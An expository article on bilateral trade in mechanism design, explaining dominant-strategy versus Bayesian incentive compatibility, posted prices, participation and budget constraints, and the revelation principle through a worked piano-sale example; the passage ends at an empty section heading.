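# Dominant-strategy and Bayesian incentive compatibility in two-sided trade, and why truthful mechanisms reduce to posted prices

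## The trading problem: one seller, one buyer and two private values

Bilateral trade is the smallest market that economists study: one seller who owns a single indivisible item, one buyer who may want it, and no agreed price. It belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economic theory that looks for rules that would bring about a desired result among people who know things the rule-maker does not. Leonid Hurwicz began the field with papers in 1960 and 1972, and he shared the 2007 prize in economic sciences with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson for it. Private information raises the same difficulty in larger markets. *Approximating Gains from Trade in Two-sided Markets via Simple Mechanisms* (Brustle, Cai and colleagues, 2017) lists stock exchanges, online advertising exchanges, eBay and Uber as markets in which self-interested sellers own the goods, rather than whoever runs the market.

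*Asymmetric information and economic institutions*, a popular account of the work behind the 2007 prize, uses the sale of a piano as its example. Erika owns the piano and Peter might buy it. Suppose it is worth $400 to her and $700 to him, and neither knows the other's value. Any price in between leaves both better off. A friend proposes that each of them write down a value and that, if Peter's is higher, he buy the piano at the midpoint. If both are honest, the price is $550 and each gains $150. If Erika writes $600 instead, the price rises to $650 and her gain to $250. Peter can also gain by misreporting. If he writes $500 and Erika honestly writes $400, he gets the piano for $450. But if she writes $600 and he writes $500, there is no sale, and they lose the $300 they could have shared.

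Erika risks losing the sale if she writes $600, because she does not know what Peter will write. She still gains on average by exaggerating a little. If she adds a few dollars to her true value, she loses only the sales in which Peter's figure was barely above it, and those would have earned her almost nothing. In every other sale, the extra dollars raise the price.

The friend who runs the rule sees what each of them writes, whether the piano moves and how much money changes hands, but she never sees their values of $400 and $700. If Peter refuses a price of $650, he may value the piano at $640 or at $50. She may have statistical knowledge, such as how much buyers of used pianos tend to be willing to pay, and theorists differ on how much of this to assume she has. Most models let the designer know the probability distribution behind each value. Čopič and Ponsatí (2016), in *Optimal robust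 bilateral trade*, assume that nobody knows more than the range in which the values lie.

### The model

Let s be the item's value to the seller and b its value to the buyer. In the examples both lie between 0 and 1, so with $1,000 as the unit Erika has s = 0.4 and Peter has b = 0.7. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, set out the version of the model that much of the later work follows. Each trader knows their own value and treats the other's as a random draw from a known probability distribution, the prior. The two draws are independent, so a seller learns nothing about the buyer's value from her own. The values are also private, meaning that Peter's would stay the same if he found out Erika's. If Erika knew of a crack in her piano's soundboard, finding out her value might change his. *Interdependent Bilateral Trade* (2025) belongs to a separate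 literature on such interdependent values.

Both traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about averages, so $50 for certain is as good as a coin toss between nothing and $100. Their payoffs are linear in money, so an extra dollar counts the same for either trader at any price. A buyer who gets the item and pays p gains b − p, and a seller who gives it up for p gains p − s. If they don't trade, both gain zero.

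A mechanism is a rule that turns the traders' messages into a probability of trade and payments. The messages can be anything, including several rounds of haggling. In a direct mechanism each trader sends only one message, a reported value, and three functions then describe the whole rule:

- x(s,b), the probability of trade;
- t_B(s,b), what the buyer pays on average;
- t_S(s,b), what the seller receives on average.

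With honest reports, the buyer's expected payoff is b·x(s,b) − t_B(s,b) and the seller's is t_S(s,b) − s·x(s,b). The values of x, t_B and t_S depend only on the reports, but each trader's payoff also depends on their true value. If Erika, whose piano is worth 0.4 to her, reports 0.6, her expected payoff is t_S(0.6,b) − 0.4·x(0.6,b). Her friend's midpoint rule is a direct mechanism with x = 1 and t_B = t_S = (s + b)/2 when the buyer's report is higher than the seller's, and x = t_B = t_S = 0 otherwise.

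The notation is more general than that rule needs in two ways. The probability x can be a fraction, because a mechanism may decide at random whether trade happens. Money can also change hands without a trade. In one of their constructions, Myerson and Satterthwaite charge the buyer whether or not he gets the item. Other theorists exclude such payments. In *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade*, for example, Dobzinski and Shaulker (2026) set the payment to zero whenever there is no trade.

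### Two ideas of a best message

To predict what a mechanism will do, we have to predict what the traders will report. The more demanding way to do this is to look for a dominant strategy, a message that is best for a trader whatever the other trader does. Erika has no dominant strategy under the midpoint rule. If Peter writes 0.7, her best figure is just under 0.7, and if he writes 0.5, it is just under 0.5, so her best figure depends on one she cannot see. Now suppose someone offers Peter the piano at a take-it-or-leave-it price of 0.5. If he values it at 0.7, he should accept whatever Erika's value or message, so he needs no beliefs about her. A mechanism is dominant-strategy incentive compatible, or DSIC, when honest reporting is a dominant strategy for both traders.

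Bayes–Nash equilibrium, which goes back to John Harsanyi's papers of 1967–68, is a weaker requirement. A strategy here is a plan that gives a message for every value the trader might have. Two plans form an equilibrium if each is best on average against the other, with the other trader's possible values weighted by the prior. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed sealed offers of the kind Erika and Peter make. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) contains an equilibrium of the midpoint rule for the case in which every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. In it, a seller with s = 0.3 asks 0.45 and a buyer with b = 0.6 bids about 0.48, so they trade at about 0.47. A buyer with b = 0.5 bids only about 0.42, so the deal fails although he values the item more than she does. Each offer is best on average given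 the prior and the other trader's plan, but not against every offer the other might make, and a trader with a different prior would make a different offer. When honest reporting by both traders is an equilibrium in this sense, the mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible, or BIC. The midpoint rule is neither DSIC nor BIC.

### Voluntary participation and the budget

A trader who expects to lose from a mechanism will stay out of it. Individual rationality requires that nobody loses by taking part, and how strict this requirement is depends on when gains and losses are measured. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) treats this question of timing systematically for efficiency. It compares six concepts of efficiency that differ in when welfare is judged and in whether incentive constraints are taken into account. Two stages matter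 for participation in trade.

Interim individual rationality requires that a trader who knows their own value but not the other's expects no loss from taking part. A buyer with b = 0.6 who gains 0.3 half the time and loses 0.1 the other half has an expected gain of 0.1, so the condition holds for him. Myerson and Satterthwaite impose this version and state that they do not require more.

Ex post individual rationality also rules out the loss of 0.1. It must hold for every pair of values and, in its strict form, for every outcome of any lottery the mechanism runs. If s = 0.3, b = 0.7 and a coin decides whether the price is 0.2 or 0.8, each trader expects to gain 0.2, but one of them always loses 0.1. Čopič and Ponsatí exclude such a rule because they allow traders to walk away after seeing the price. That assumption suits a private sale, where Peter can still refuse to buy. The interim version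 suits cases in which the traders can bind themselves beforehand.

The other constraint concerns outside money. Exact budget balance, usually called strong budget balance in the literature, means that the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays in every outcome, so if he pays 0.5, she gets 0.5. The no-deficit condition, or weak budget balance, also lets the buyer pay 0.6 while the seller gets 0.5, with 0.1 left over for a broker or the state. Both conditions forbid a rule under which the buyer pays 0.4 and the seller gets 0.7, because someone else would have to supply the other 0.3.

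Brustle and colleagues distinguish two looser versions, which apply the same tests only to averages over all the values the traders might have. A rule that collects 0.1 too much for half of the value pairs and pays out 0.1 too much for the other half passes on average but fails in every sale. A platform that runs thousands of sales might accept that, but Erika's friend would need a cash reserve.

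### Gains from trade and welfare

Two measures of a rule's performance are the gains from trade and welfare. The gains from trade are b − s if the item changes hands and zero otherwise. Welfare is the item's value to whoever ends up with it, so it is b after a trade and s otherwise. Welfare always equals the gains from trade plus s, and s does not depend on the rule, so a rule that maximizes average welfare also maximizes average gains.

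A rule can achieve a different fraction of the best possible welfare than of the best possible gains from trade. Brustle and colleagues take a buyer with a value of $5 and a seller with a value of $3. If they do not trade, welfare is $3 out of a possible $5, or 60 percent, while the gains are zero out of a possible $2. A rule that never trades can therefore achieve a large fraction of the best possible welfare if the seller values the item highly. Deng, Mao and colleagues (2021) observe in *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade* that never trading is often a good approximation to the best possible welfare.

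A guarantee about gains is therefore stronger than one about welfare. A rule that always secures half of the possible gains also secures at least half of the possible welfare, because it keeps all of the seller's original value, but the reverse does not follow. If no rule can guarantee a given fraction of the welfare, none can guarantee that fraction of the gains, so the negative results about welfare in *Interdependent Bilateral Trade* also apply to the gains from trade.

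Deng and colleagues also define the two benchmarks against which researchers compare mechanisms. The first-best is the average gain if trade happens whenever b exceeds s, as it would if the designer knew both values. The second-best is the largest average gain that a BIC and interim individually rational mechanism can achieve without ever running a deficit.

### The uniform example

The example used throughout has both values drawn independently and uniformly from [0,1], so every number between 0 and 1 is equally likely for each trader. In a square with the seller's value s along the bottom and the buyer's value b up the side, each point is a possible pair of values. Trade is efficient at the points above the diagonal, which make up half of the square, so it is efficient half the time. Myerson and Satterthwaite calculate that when trade is efficient, the buyer's value exceeds the seller's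 by 1/3 on average. The first-best gains are therefore 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

A formula in Kang, Pernice and Vondrák (2021), in *Fixed-Price Approximations in Bilateral Trade*, gives the same number in a way that will be useful later. Let F(t) be the probability that a value is at most t, and let both traders have the same F. Then

first-best gains = ∫ F(t)(1 − F(t)) dt.

The product F(t)(1 − F(t)) is the probability that the seller's value is below t and the buyer's is above it, so that both would accept t as a price. Integrating this product over all t gives the average amount by which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's, counting it as zero when the seller's value is higher. In the uniform case F(t) = t, and the integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1 is 1/6.

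The seller's value averages 1/2 and the maximum expected gain from trade is 1/6, so first-best welfare is 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. A rule that forbids trade leaves welfare at 1/2, three quarters of the maximum, but achieves none of the gain from trade.

### A posted price

The simplest rule that does better is a posted price. Someone sets a price p before the traders report anything, each trader accepts or refuses, and the item changes hands at p if and only if both accept. The seller does best to accept when s is at most p, and the buyer when b is at least p. Colini-Baldeschi, Goldberg and colleagues (2017), in *Fixed Price Approximability of the Optimal Gain From Trade*, give the example of a seller who values an item at $4 and a buyer who values it at $10. Any price from $4 to $10 produces the full gain of $6, and any other price produces no gain.

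The price may depend on the priors, so the designer can use whatever she knows about pianos in general, but it may not depend on what Erika or Peter reports about this piano. It may also come from a lottery that ignores their reports, which makes it a random posted price. If Erika names the price and Peter accepts or refuses it, the result is not a posted price in this sense, because the price she names depends on her value.

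A posted price meets all the stricter conditions. Each trader has a dominant strategy, nobody trades at a loss, and the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays. But some worthwhile trades don't happen. In the uniform example, a price of 1/2 leads to a sale only when s is at most 1/2 and b is at least 1/2, which happens a quarter of the time, although trade is worthwhile half the time. A seller with value 0.1 and a buyer with value 0.4 don't trade and forgo a gain of 0.3.

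Posted prices are essentially the only mechanisms that give each trader a dominant strategy, as Hagerty and Rogerson (1987) showed in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*. A rule that used the reports to find a price between 0.1 and 0.4 would therefore generally not give both traders a dominant strategy. The remaining questions are why the result holds, which of the conditions on truth-telling, participation and the budget it needs, and how much mutually beneficial trade is lost under each standard of truth-telling.

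## What each standard of truth-telling asks of the two traders

A posted price is DSIC, the midpoint rule is not even BIC, and some rules are BIC but not DSIC. The two definitions differ only by an averaging step, but that step determines how freely the designer can set payments and how much she has to know about the traders.

### The inequalities

Suppose that the buyer's value is b and that he considers reporting b′ instead. A direct mechanism is DSIC for him if, for every s, b and b′,

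b·x(s,b) − t_B(s,b) ≥ b·x(s,b′) − t_B(s,b′).

The left side is his payoff from the truth and the right side his payoff from the lie, with his true value b multiplying the probability of trade on both. For the seller, the condition is that for every b, s and s′,

t_S(s,b) − s·x(s,b) ≥ t_S(s′,b) − s·x(s′,b).

BIC puts an average around each side:

E_s[ b·x(s,b) − t_B(s,b) ] ≥ E_s[ b·x(s,b′) − t_B(s,b′) ] for every b and b′,

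E_b[ t_S(s,b) − s·x(s,b) ] ≥ E_b[ t_S(s′,b) − s·x(s′,b) ] for every s and s′.

E_s is the average over the seller's possible values, weighted by the prior, and E_b is the same average over the buyer's values. The outcome depends on the seller's report rather than her actual value, so averaging over her values assumes that she reports honestly. Weighting them by the prior assumes that the buyer believes it. DSIC requires neither assumption. If the seller has a hundred possible values, DSIC imposes a hundred inequalities for each lie the buyer might tell, while BIC imposes one.

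An inequality that holds for every s also holds on average over any distribution of s, so a DSIC mechanism is BIC under every prior. A BIC mechanism need not be DSIC, because a lie that raises the payoff for some values of s may still lower it on average.

Both standards average over the mechanism's own randomness, because x, t_B and t_S are already averages over it. *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) defines DSIC for randomized mechanisms with an expectation over this randomness but not over the other trader's value. A stricter version of DSIC requires honesty to be best for every outcome of the randomness. A random posted price meets this version too, because honest answers are best at every price that could be drawn.

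### Payments when truth is a dominant strategy

The DSIC inequalities leave the designer very little choice over payments. Fix the seller's report s, and let u(b) be the payoff of an honest buyer with value b. A buyer with value b who reports b′ gets what an honest b′ would get, plus an extra b − b′ whenever he receives the item, so his payoff is u(b′) + (b − b′)·x(s,b′). Honesty has to be at least as good for him, and a buyer with value b′ must not want to report b. For b greater than b′, the two conditions together give

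x(s,b′) ≤ [u(b) − u(b′)] / (b − b′) ≤ x(s,b).

So the probability of trade can never fall as the buyer's value rises. If we let b′ approach b, we also find that u rises at the rate x(s,b), which means that u(b) equals u(0) plus the integral of x(s,t) from t = 0 to b. The payment follows:

t_B(s,b) = b·x(s,b) − ∫₀ᵇ x(s,t) dt − u(0).

Conversely, if x never decreases as b rises, these payments make truthful reporting best for the buyer. Once the designer has chosen when trade happens, the only remaining choice is u(0), which may depend on s but not on b.

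This constant, u(0), is the payoff of a buyer who values the item at zero. Ex post individual rationality requires it to be at least zero. That condition alone would let the mechanism give every buyer 0.05, which would not affect his incentives, but the mechanism would then run a deficit when b = 0. Such a buyer pays at most zero, the seller must receive at least s·x(s,0) ≥ 0, and without a deficit the buyer pays at least what the seller receives. Both payments are therefore zero, and so is u(0).

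For the seller the direction reverses. Her probability of trade can never rise with s, and the seller with value 1 takes the place of the buyer with value 0:

t_S(s,b) = s·x(s,b) + ∫ₛ¹ x(t,b) dt.

The formulas are easiest to read when the rule is yes-or-no, so that x is always 0 or 1. Given s, the buyer then trades if b is above a threshold and doesn't if it is below. If he trades, he pays b minus the distance from the threshold to b, which equals the threshold, the lowest value at which he would still have traded. Similarly, the seller receives the highest value at which she would still have sold.

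Myerson and Satterthwaite use such threshold prices for a broker maximizing his profit. In the uniform example, his best rule is to trade when b − s is at least 1/2, with the buyer paying s + 1/2 and the seller receiving b − 1/2. If s = 0.2 and b = 0.8, the buyer pays 0.7, the seller gets 0.3, and the broker keeps 0.4. The seller's price depends only on b, so overstating her value cannot raise it and may lose her a profitable sale. Understating her value only adds sales at prices below what the item is worth to her.

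Schwartz and Wen (2008), in *A Revelation Principle for Dominant Strategy Implementation*, extend this reading to quantities. They prove that in every DSIC mechanism each trader in effect faces a schedule of unit prices. These prices may depend on the others' reports, but neither they nor any lump sum the trader pays can depend on the trader's own report. The mechanism picks the quantity the trader would have chosen from the schedule. With a single item, the quantity is the probability of getting it.

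An example from Čopič and Ponsatí uses such a schedule. When b exceeds s, trade happens with probability b − s, at the price halfway between the reports. The price is the same as under the midpoint rule of Erika's friend, but now a higher report from Erika also makes the sale less likely. If her value is s and she reports r, her expected gain is (b − r)·((r + b)/2 − s). The derivative with respect to r is s − r, so she does best to report r = s, whatever b is. With s = 0.2 and b = 0.8, the buyer gets the item with probability 0.6. On his schedule, the price per unit of probability rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and averages 0.5, the midpoint.

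### Payments when truth is best on average

The same algebra works for BIC if averages replace the individual terms. Let X_S(s) be the seller's probability of trade averaged over b, and X_B(b) the buyer's averaged over s. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that X_S never rises with s and X_B never falls with b. They also prove that a seller with value s expects the payoff of a seller with value 1, plus the integral of X_S from s to 1. Similarly, a buyer with value b expects the payoff of the buyer with the lowest value, plus the integral of X_B from that lowest value to b. Interim individual rationality therefore needs checking only for the buyer with the lowest value and the seller with the highest, because every other buyer or seller expects at least as much as the one checked on the same side.

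BIC does not restrict x or the payments at any particular pair of values. Consider a deliberately useless rule for the uniform example, in which trade happens, with no payment, if exactly one report is below 1/2. Whatever a trader reports, the chance of trade is one half, so lying gains him nothing and the rule is BIC. But a buyer who faces s = 0.7 gets the item if he reports 0.3 and not if he reports 0.9. His probability of trade falls as his report rises, so no payments could make this rule DSIC.

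A mechanism can also use both kinds of payment. In *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets* (2026), the buyer's payment comes from the averaged formula, while each selected seller receives a threshold price.

### A rule that passes one test and fails the other

A better rule for the uniform example is to trade when b − s is at least 1/4, at the price (s + b)/3 + 1/6. This rule comes from an equilibrium of the sealed-offer game that Chatterjee and Samuelson studied, and no BIC rule that meets the participation and budget conditions gives larger expected gains.

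Take a seller with s = 0.2 who reports r. She sells when b is at least r + 1/4, so if she believes that b is uniform on [0,1] she expects

∫ [ (r + b)/3 + 1/6 − 0.2 ] db, with b running from r + 1/4 to 1.

For a seller with a value of 0.2, the derivative of expected payoff with respect to the report r is 0.2 − r. For a seller with value s, it is s − r, which is positive when r is below s and negative when r is above s, so the best report is the true value.

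At that point, her gain from raising her report slightly equals her loss. If she raises it by a small amount δ, the price rises by δ/3 in every sale she still makes. She sells with probability 0.55, so she gains about 0.183δ. She also loses the sales to buyers just above 0.45, which happen with probability δ. Each would have earned her about 0.183 at a price of about 0.383, so she loses about 0.183δ. With the quarter-point gap, even her least profitable sale earns a profit, which is not true under the midpoint rule.

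The seller's expected payoff from honesty is 0.151. A moderate lie, such as a report of 0.3, lowers it only to 0.146. The same calculation for a buyer who believes that s is uniform on [0,1] gives a derivative of b − r, so the rule is BIC for both traders.

The rule is not DSIC, because the seller would sometimes lie if she knew the buyer's value. Suppose she finds out that b = 0.8. An honest report of 0.2 gives a price of 0.50. Reporting 0.55, the highest report that still leads to a sale, raises the price to about 0.62. She would also lie if she found out that b = 0.4. The gap between their values is then only 0.2, so an honest report leads to no sale, but a report of 0.15 gets her a price of 0.35 for an item worth 0.2 to her.

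The threshold prices show what DSIC would have required. For the same trading rule, the seller would have to receive b − 1/4 instead of (s + b)/3 + 1/6. For a seller with s = 0.2:

| Buyer's value | Price if she reports 0.2 | Threshold price | Price if she reports the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.383 | 0.20 | 0.383 |
| 0.60 | 0.433 | 0.35 | 0.483 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.55 | 0.617 |
| 1.00 | 0.567 | 0.75 | 0.750 |

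When a seller with value s = 0.2 reports honestly, the price is above her threshold price if the buyer's value b is below 0.725, and below it if b is above 0.725. Over all her sales, the price and the threshold price both average 0.475. BIC requires only that these averages be equal, whereas DSIC requires the price she receives to equal her threshold price for every b. The buyer's threshold price is s + 1/4, so at b = 0.8 he would pay 0.45 under DSIC while she received 0.55, and someone else would have to supply the 0.10 difference.

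### When beliefs change

Honesty is sure to maximize a trader's expected gain only if her beliefs match those the mechanism assumes. Suppose that the same seller, with s = 0.2, believes that b is uniform on [1/2, 1], perhaps because the buyer arrived in an expensive car. She now expects a certain sale at any report up to 0.25, so raising her report to 0.25 increases the price without losing sales. Above 0.25, a higher report does lose sales, and the derivative of her expected gain is proportional to 0.2 − r, which is negative. Her best report is therefore 0.25, which gives her an expected gain of 0.300 instead of the 0.283 she would get from honesty. Every seller with a value below 1/4 who has this belief reports exactly 1/4, while those between 1/4 and 3/4 still report the truth.

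The change also affects the buyer. Suppose he has b = 0.45, still thinks s is uniform on [0,1], and knows what the seller believes about him. He works out that she will never report less than 0.25, so an honest report of 0.45 can't lead to a sale. If he reports 0.50 instead, he trades with every seller whose value is at most 1/4, at a price of about 0.417, and makes a small profit. He lies because of what he believes about her beliefs, since neither the rule nor his own belief about s has changed.

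Dobzinski and Shaulker raise this as a general problem with BIC mechanisms. They point out that equilibria tend to depend critically on both traders knowing the distributions precisely, and a slight error by one of them may leave no meaningful guarantee about the mechanism's performance. Traders with wrong beliefs sometimes still report truthfully, as the sellers above 1/4 do, but the designer cannot count on this.

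### Truth under every belief

A designer might respond by looking for a rule that is truthful under every belief the traders could have. With private values, only DSIC rules qualify. If a rule is not DSIC for the seller, then for some buyer's value, say 0.8, a seller with value s gains by reporting s′. If she is certain that the buyer's value is 0.8, lying raises her expected gain, so the rule is not truthful under that belief. A belief that puts 99 percent of the weight on 0.8 will usually also work, and a large enough weight short of certainty always will when payments are bounded. Conversely, a DSIC rule is truthful under every belief, because inequalities that hold case by case also hold on average.

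The result goes back to Ledyard (1978), in *Incentive compatibility and incomplete information*. Several earlier theorems, including Hurwicz's for exchange economies, had shown that people can often gain by distorting what they tell a collective decision procedure. Ledyard's equivalence means that replacing dominant strategies with a Bayesian standard gets around these theorems only for a restricted set of beliefs.

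Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris extended the analysis in *Robust mechanism design* (2005) to beliefs of any complexity, including beliefs about the other person's beliefs, such as those that led the buyer with b = 0.45 to lie. Their equivalence can fail when the designer would accept any of several outcomes for the same values, because a mechanism could then use people's beliefs to choose among those outcomes. This happens even in some settings with a balanced budget. Čopič and Ponsatí point out that the equivalence holds whenever there are only two agents, as in bilateral trade.

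The restriction to private values matters because the argument strictly proves only ex post incentive compatibility, which is slightly weaker than DSIC. Under this property, honesty is best for every pair of values as long as the other trader is honest too. With private values the two properties are equivalent, because Peter's payoff depends on Erika's report and not on her true value, and an honest Erika could have made any of the possible reports. They differ if Erika knows about a crack in the soundboard. Her report sets the price, but the crack lowers what Peter gets, so his honest report may be best if she admits to the crack and a mistake if she conceals it. *Interdependent Bilateral Trade* shows that in such settings even the ex post property can be too restrictive for a mechanism to come close to the best possible welfare.

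### Wilson's case against agreed priors

A practical argument for DSIC comes from the economist Robert Wilson. Bergemann and Morris (2012) take his 1987 statement of it as the starting point of *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*. Wilson thought game theory was at its best when it analysed trading rules, which are often common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. He thought it deficient when it assumed that one person's probability assessments about another are also common knowledge. "Only by repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions will the theory approximate reality," he wrote. He had already argued in 1985 that trading rules should be "belief-free", and in 1972 Hurwicz had asked for mechanisms that do not depend on assumptions about how people's willingness to pay is distributed.

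The 1/4-gap rule shows that a BIC rule can depend on strong assumptions about the traders' beliefs. Erika has to believe that Peter's value is uniform on [0,1] and expect him to be honest. That expectation is reasonable only if he believes that her value is uniform and expects her to be honest, and so on. Two people trading a used piano are unlikely to share all of these beliefs, and the friend who runs the rule cannot check, because she never observes them.

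A designer's uncertainty about what people believe does not by itself justify a simple rule, because she could just ask them, as Chung and Ely (2004) point out in *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*. The fewer assumptions she makes, the more questions she should ask, which naturally leads to a very complicated mechanism. Chung and Ely defend dominant strategies by looking at the worst case. Their designer is an auctioneer who trusts her estimate of how bidders' values are distributed but knows nothing reliable about their beliefs. A dominant-strategy auction brings her the same expected revenue whatever the bidders believe, while a Bayesian incentive-compatible (BIC) auction may do well under some beliefs and badly under others.

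Chung and Ely prove that, under a standard condition on the distribution of values, there are beliefs at which no BIC auction earns more than the best dominant-strategy auction. An auctioneer who judges mechanisms by their worst case can therefore choose a dominant-strategy auction. For some distributions that violate the condition, no belief the auctioneer could hold about the bidders' beliefs would make a dominant-strategy auction her best choice. The auctioneer in their model keeps whatever the bidders pay, but Erika's friend has to pass Peter's money on to Erika. Under DSIC, this restricts the friend far more than it would restrict an auctioneer.

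## Why it is enough to study truthful rules: the revelation principle

DSIC and BIC are conditions on direct mechanisms, in which each trader reports a value. Most bargaining works differently. Erika might ask $650 for the piano, Peter might offer $450, and they might haggle for a week before they settle or give up. In such a game the traders rarely say what the piano is worth to them, and exaggeration is often part of an equilibrium. The revelation principle is the theorem that lets economists study only direct mechanisms in which honesty is best, because no equilibrium outcome is lost by doing so. Each standard of truth-telling has its own version:

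- If a mechanism of any kind gives each trader a dominant strategy for every value they might have, some DSIC direct mechanism leads to the same outcome for every pair of values.
- If a mechanism of any kind has a Bayes–Nash equilibrium under some prior, some direct mechanism is BIC under that prior and leads to the same outcome for every pair of values when both traders are honest.

### Where the principle came from

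The dominant-strategy version goes back to the philosopher Allan Gibbard's work on voting. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) proved that every significant voting system without an element of chance sometimes rewards a voter for misstating their preferences. Gibbard derived this from a theorem about game forms, which are games with no payoffs attached to their outcomes. The theorem states that only a trivial game form can guarantee every player a dominant strategy whatever the players' preferences are.

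To connect games with voting, Gibbard treated a voting scheme as a game form in which each preference ordering has a strategy that honestly represents it. Vlek, in the lecture slides *Allan Gibbard*, writes this as

v(P₁, …, Pₙ) = g(σ₁(P₁), …, σₙ(Pₙ)),

where σₖ turns voter k's preferences Pₖ into a strategy and g gives the outcome of the game. The proof of the revelation principle uses the same composition. Gibbard's negative result does not rule out posted prices, because his players may rank the outcomes in any way at all. In bilateral trade, both traders prefer more money to less, and a single number describes how much each wants the item.

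According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, several researchers independently extended the principle to Bayes–Nash equilibrium, including Partha Dasgupta, Peter Hammond and Eric Maskin in 1979 and Roger Myerson the same year. Myerson's version had circulated since July 1977 as a working paper, *Incentive Compatability and the Bargaining Problem*. In 1983, Myerson and Satterthwaite described the result as "well known and very general".

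### The proof by simulation

Let g(m_S, m_B) be the outcome of the original game when the seller sends the message m_S and the buyer sends m_B. If the game has several rounds, a message is a complete plan of what to do at every point. Let σ_S(s) be the message a seller with value s sends in equilibrium, and σ_B(b) the message a buyer with value b sends.

Erika's friend can replace this game with a direct mechanism. She privately asks each trader for a value, works out the messages σ_S(s) and σ_B(b), and carries out the outcome g(σ_S(s), σ_B(b)). If a buyer with value b reports b′ instead, she sends σ_B(b′) on his behalf, a message he could have sent himself in the original game.

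Write u_B(b; m_S, m_B) for the payoff of a buyer with value b. If σ_B(b) is his dominant strategy, then for every m_S and m_B

u_B(b; m_S, σ_B(b)) ≥ u_B(b; m_S, m_B).

Putting σ_S(s) in place of m_S and σ_B(b′) in place of m_B gives the DSIC inequality. In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, his message is best only on average, so for every m_B

E_s[ u_B(b; σ_S(s), σ_B(b)) ] ≥ E_s[ u_B(b; σ_S(s), m_B) ].

Substituting σ_B(b′) for m_B gives the BIC inequality, and the same argument works for the seller. Myerson and Satterthwaite explain that a trader who wanted to lie to the friend would have had "an incentive to lie to himself in the original game".

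The proofs differ in what they assume about the other trader. With dominant strategies, honesty is best for Peter even if Erika lies to the friend, because the friend turns any report of Erika's into some message and Peter's dominant strategy is best against every message. In the Bayes–Nash proof, his honesty is best only if Erika is honest too and her value comes from the prior. The friend can work out a dominant strategy from the rules of the game and the trader's value alone, but she usually needs to know the prior to simulate Bayes–Nash equilibrium offers.

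### Participation and the budget

Individual rationality and budget balance carry over because, for each pair of values, the new mechanism gives the item to the same person with the same probability and has the same payments as the old one. Each trader's gain is therefore the same, case by case and on average, so a game that is individually rational in the interim or ex post sense becomes a direct mechanism that is individually rational in the same sense. If the original game lets Peter walk away after he sees the price, walking away is part of his plan, and the friend does it for him.

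The friend carries out only outcomes of the original game, so if the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays in every outcome of that game, the same is true in the direct mechanism. The same reasoning applies to the no-deficit condition. The week of haggling disappears, but if the delay lowered the traders' payoffs, the friend has to reproduce that loss, for instance by lowering the probability of trade.

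### One conversion in full

The split-the-difference game of Chatterjee and Samuelson is the midpoint rule that Erika's friend first proposed, except that a bid equal to the ask also leads to a sale. In one equilibrium with uniform values, the seller asks 2s/3 + 1/4 and the buyer bids 2b/3 + 1/12.

We can check the seller's side. The buyer's bids are spread evenly from 1/12 to 3/4, with density 3/2. If the seller raises her ask a by a small δ, the price rises by δ/2 whenever she still sells, which happens with probability (3/2)(3/4 − a). She also loses sales to buyers who bid just above a, which had probability (3/2)δ and would have earned her a − s each. Her ask is best when the gain equals the loss, so (3/4 − a)/2 = a − s, which gives a = 2s/3 + 1/4. The same reasoning for the buyer, who faces asks spread evenly from 1/4 to 11/12, gives a bid of 2b/3 + 1/12.

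A seller with s = 0.2 therefore asks 0.383, a buyer with b = 0.8 bids 0.617, and they trade at 0.50. The table also includes the values of Erika and Peter, and a pair whose values are closer together.

| s | b | Ask | Bid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.383 | 0.617 | sale at 0.500 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.517 | 0.550 | sale at 0.533 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.583 | 0.550 | no sale |

To convert the game, the friend asks the buyer and seller for their values and calculates the offers herself. The bid reaches the ask when 2b/3 + 1/12 ≥ 2s/3 + 1/4, which simplifies to b − s ≥ 1/4. The midpoint of the two offers is (s + b)/3 + 1/6. This is the 1/4-gap rule, which passed the direct test for BIC, as the revelation principle implies it must. If a seller with s = 0.2 reports 0.3, the friend asks 0.45 for her instead of 0.383. The seller could have asked 0.45 in the original game if that had been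 better for her.

### What the principle buys

If no truthful rule can achieve something, no bargaining protocol can achieve it in equilibrium either. For example, Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that under any BIC and interim individually rational rule with uniform values, b − s must average at least 1/2 over the sales that take place. By the revelation principle, this also holds for equilibria of sealed offers, haggling by letter and any other protocol, provided that either trader can refuse to take part. The average is exactly 1/2 under both the 1/4-gap rule and a posted price of 1/2. It would be only 1/3 if every worthwhile trade took place, so no protocol can make all those trades happen in equilibrium.

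The dominant-strategy version works the same way. Under the conditions of the posted-price theorem, any protocol that gives both traders dominant strategies, however many rounds it has, produces the same outcomes as a posted price, which may be random.

The principle also makes it possible to search for the best rule. Nobody can list every bargaining game, but a direct mechanism is only a few functions of s and b, and maximizing over those functions is a well-defined problem. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes how researchers solve that problem and then "translate back" the solution into a more realistic institution. Myerson and Satterthwaite found the 1/4-gap rule this way and recognized the split-the-difference game as a realistic version of it. The game matches the best truthful rule for the priors in their example, but Mark Satterthwaite and Steven Williams showed in 1989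 that for almost all other priors its equilibria fall short of that rule.

### One equilibrium at a time

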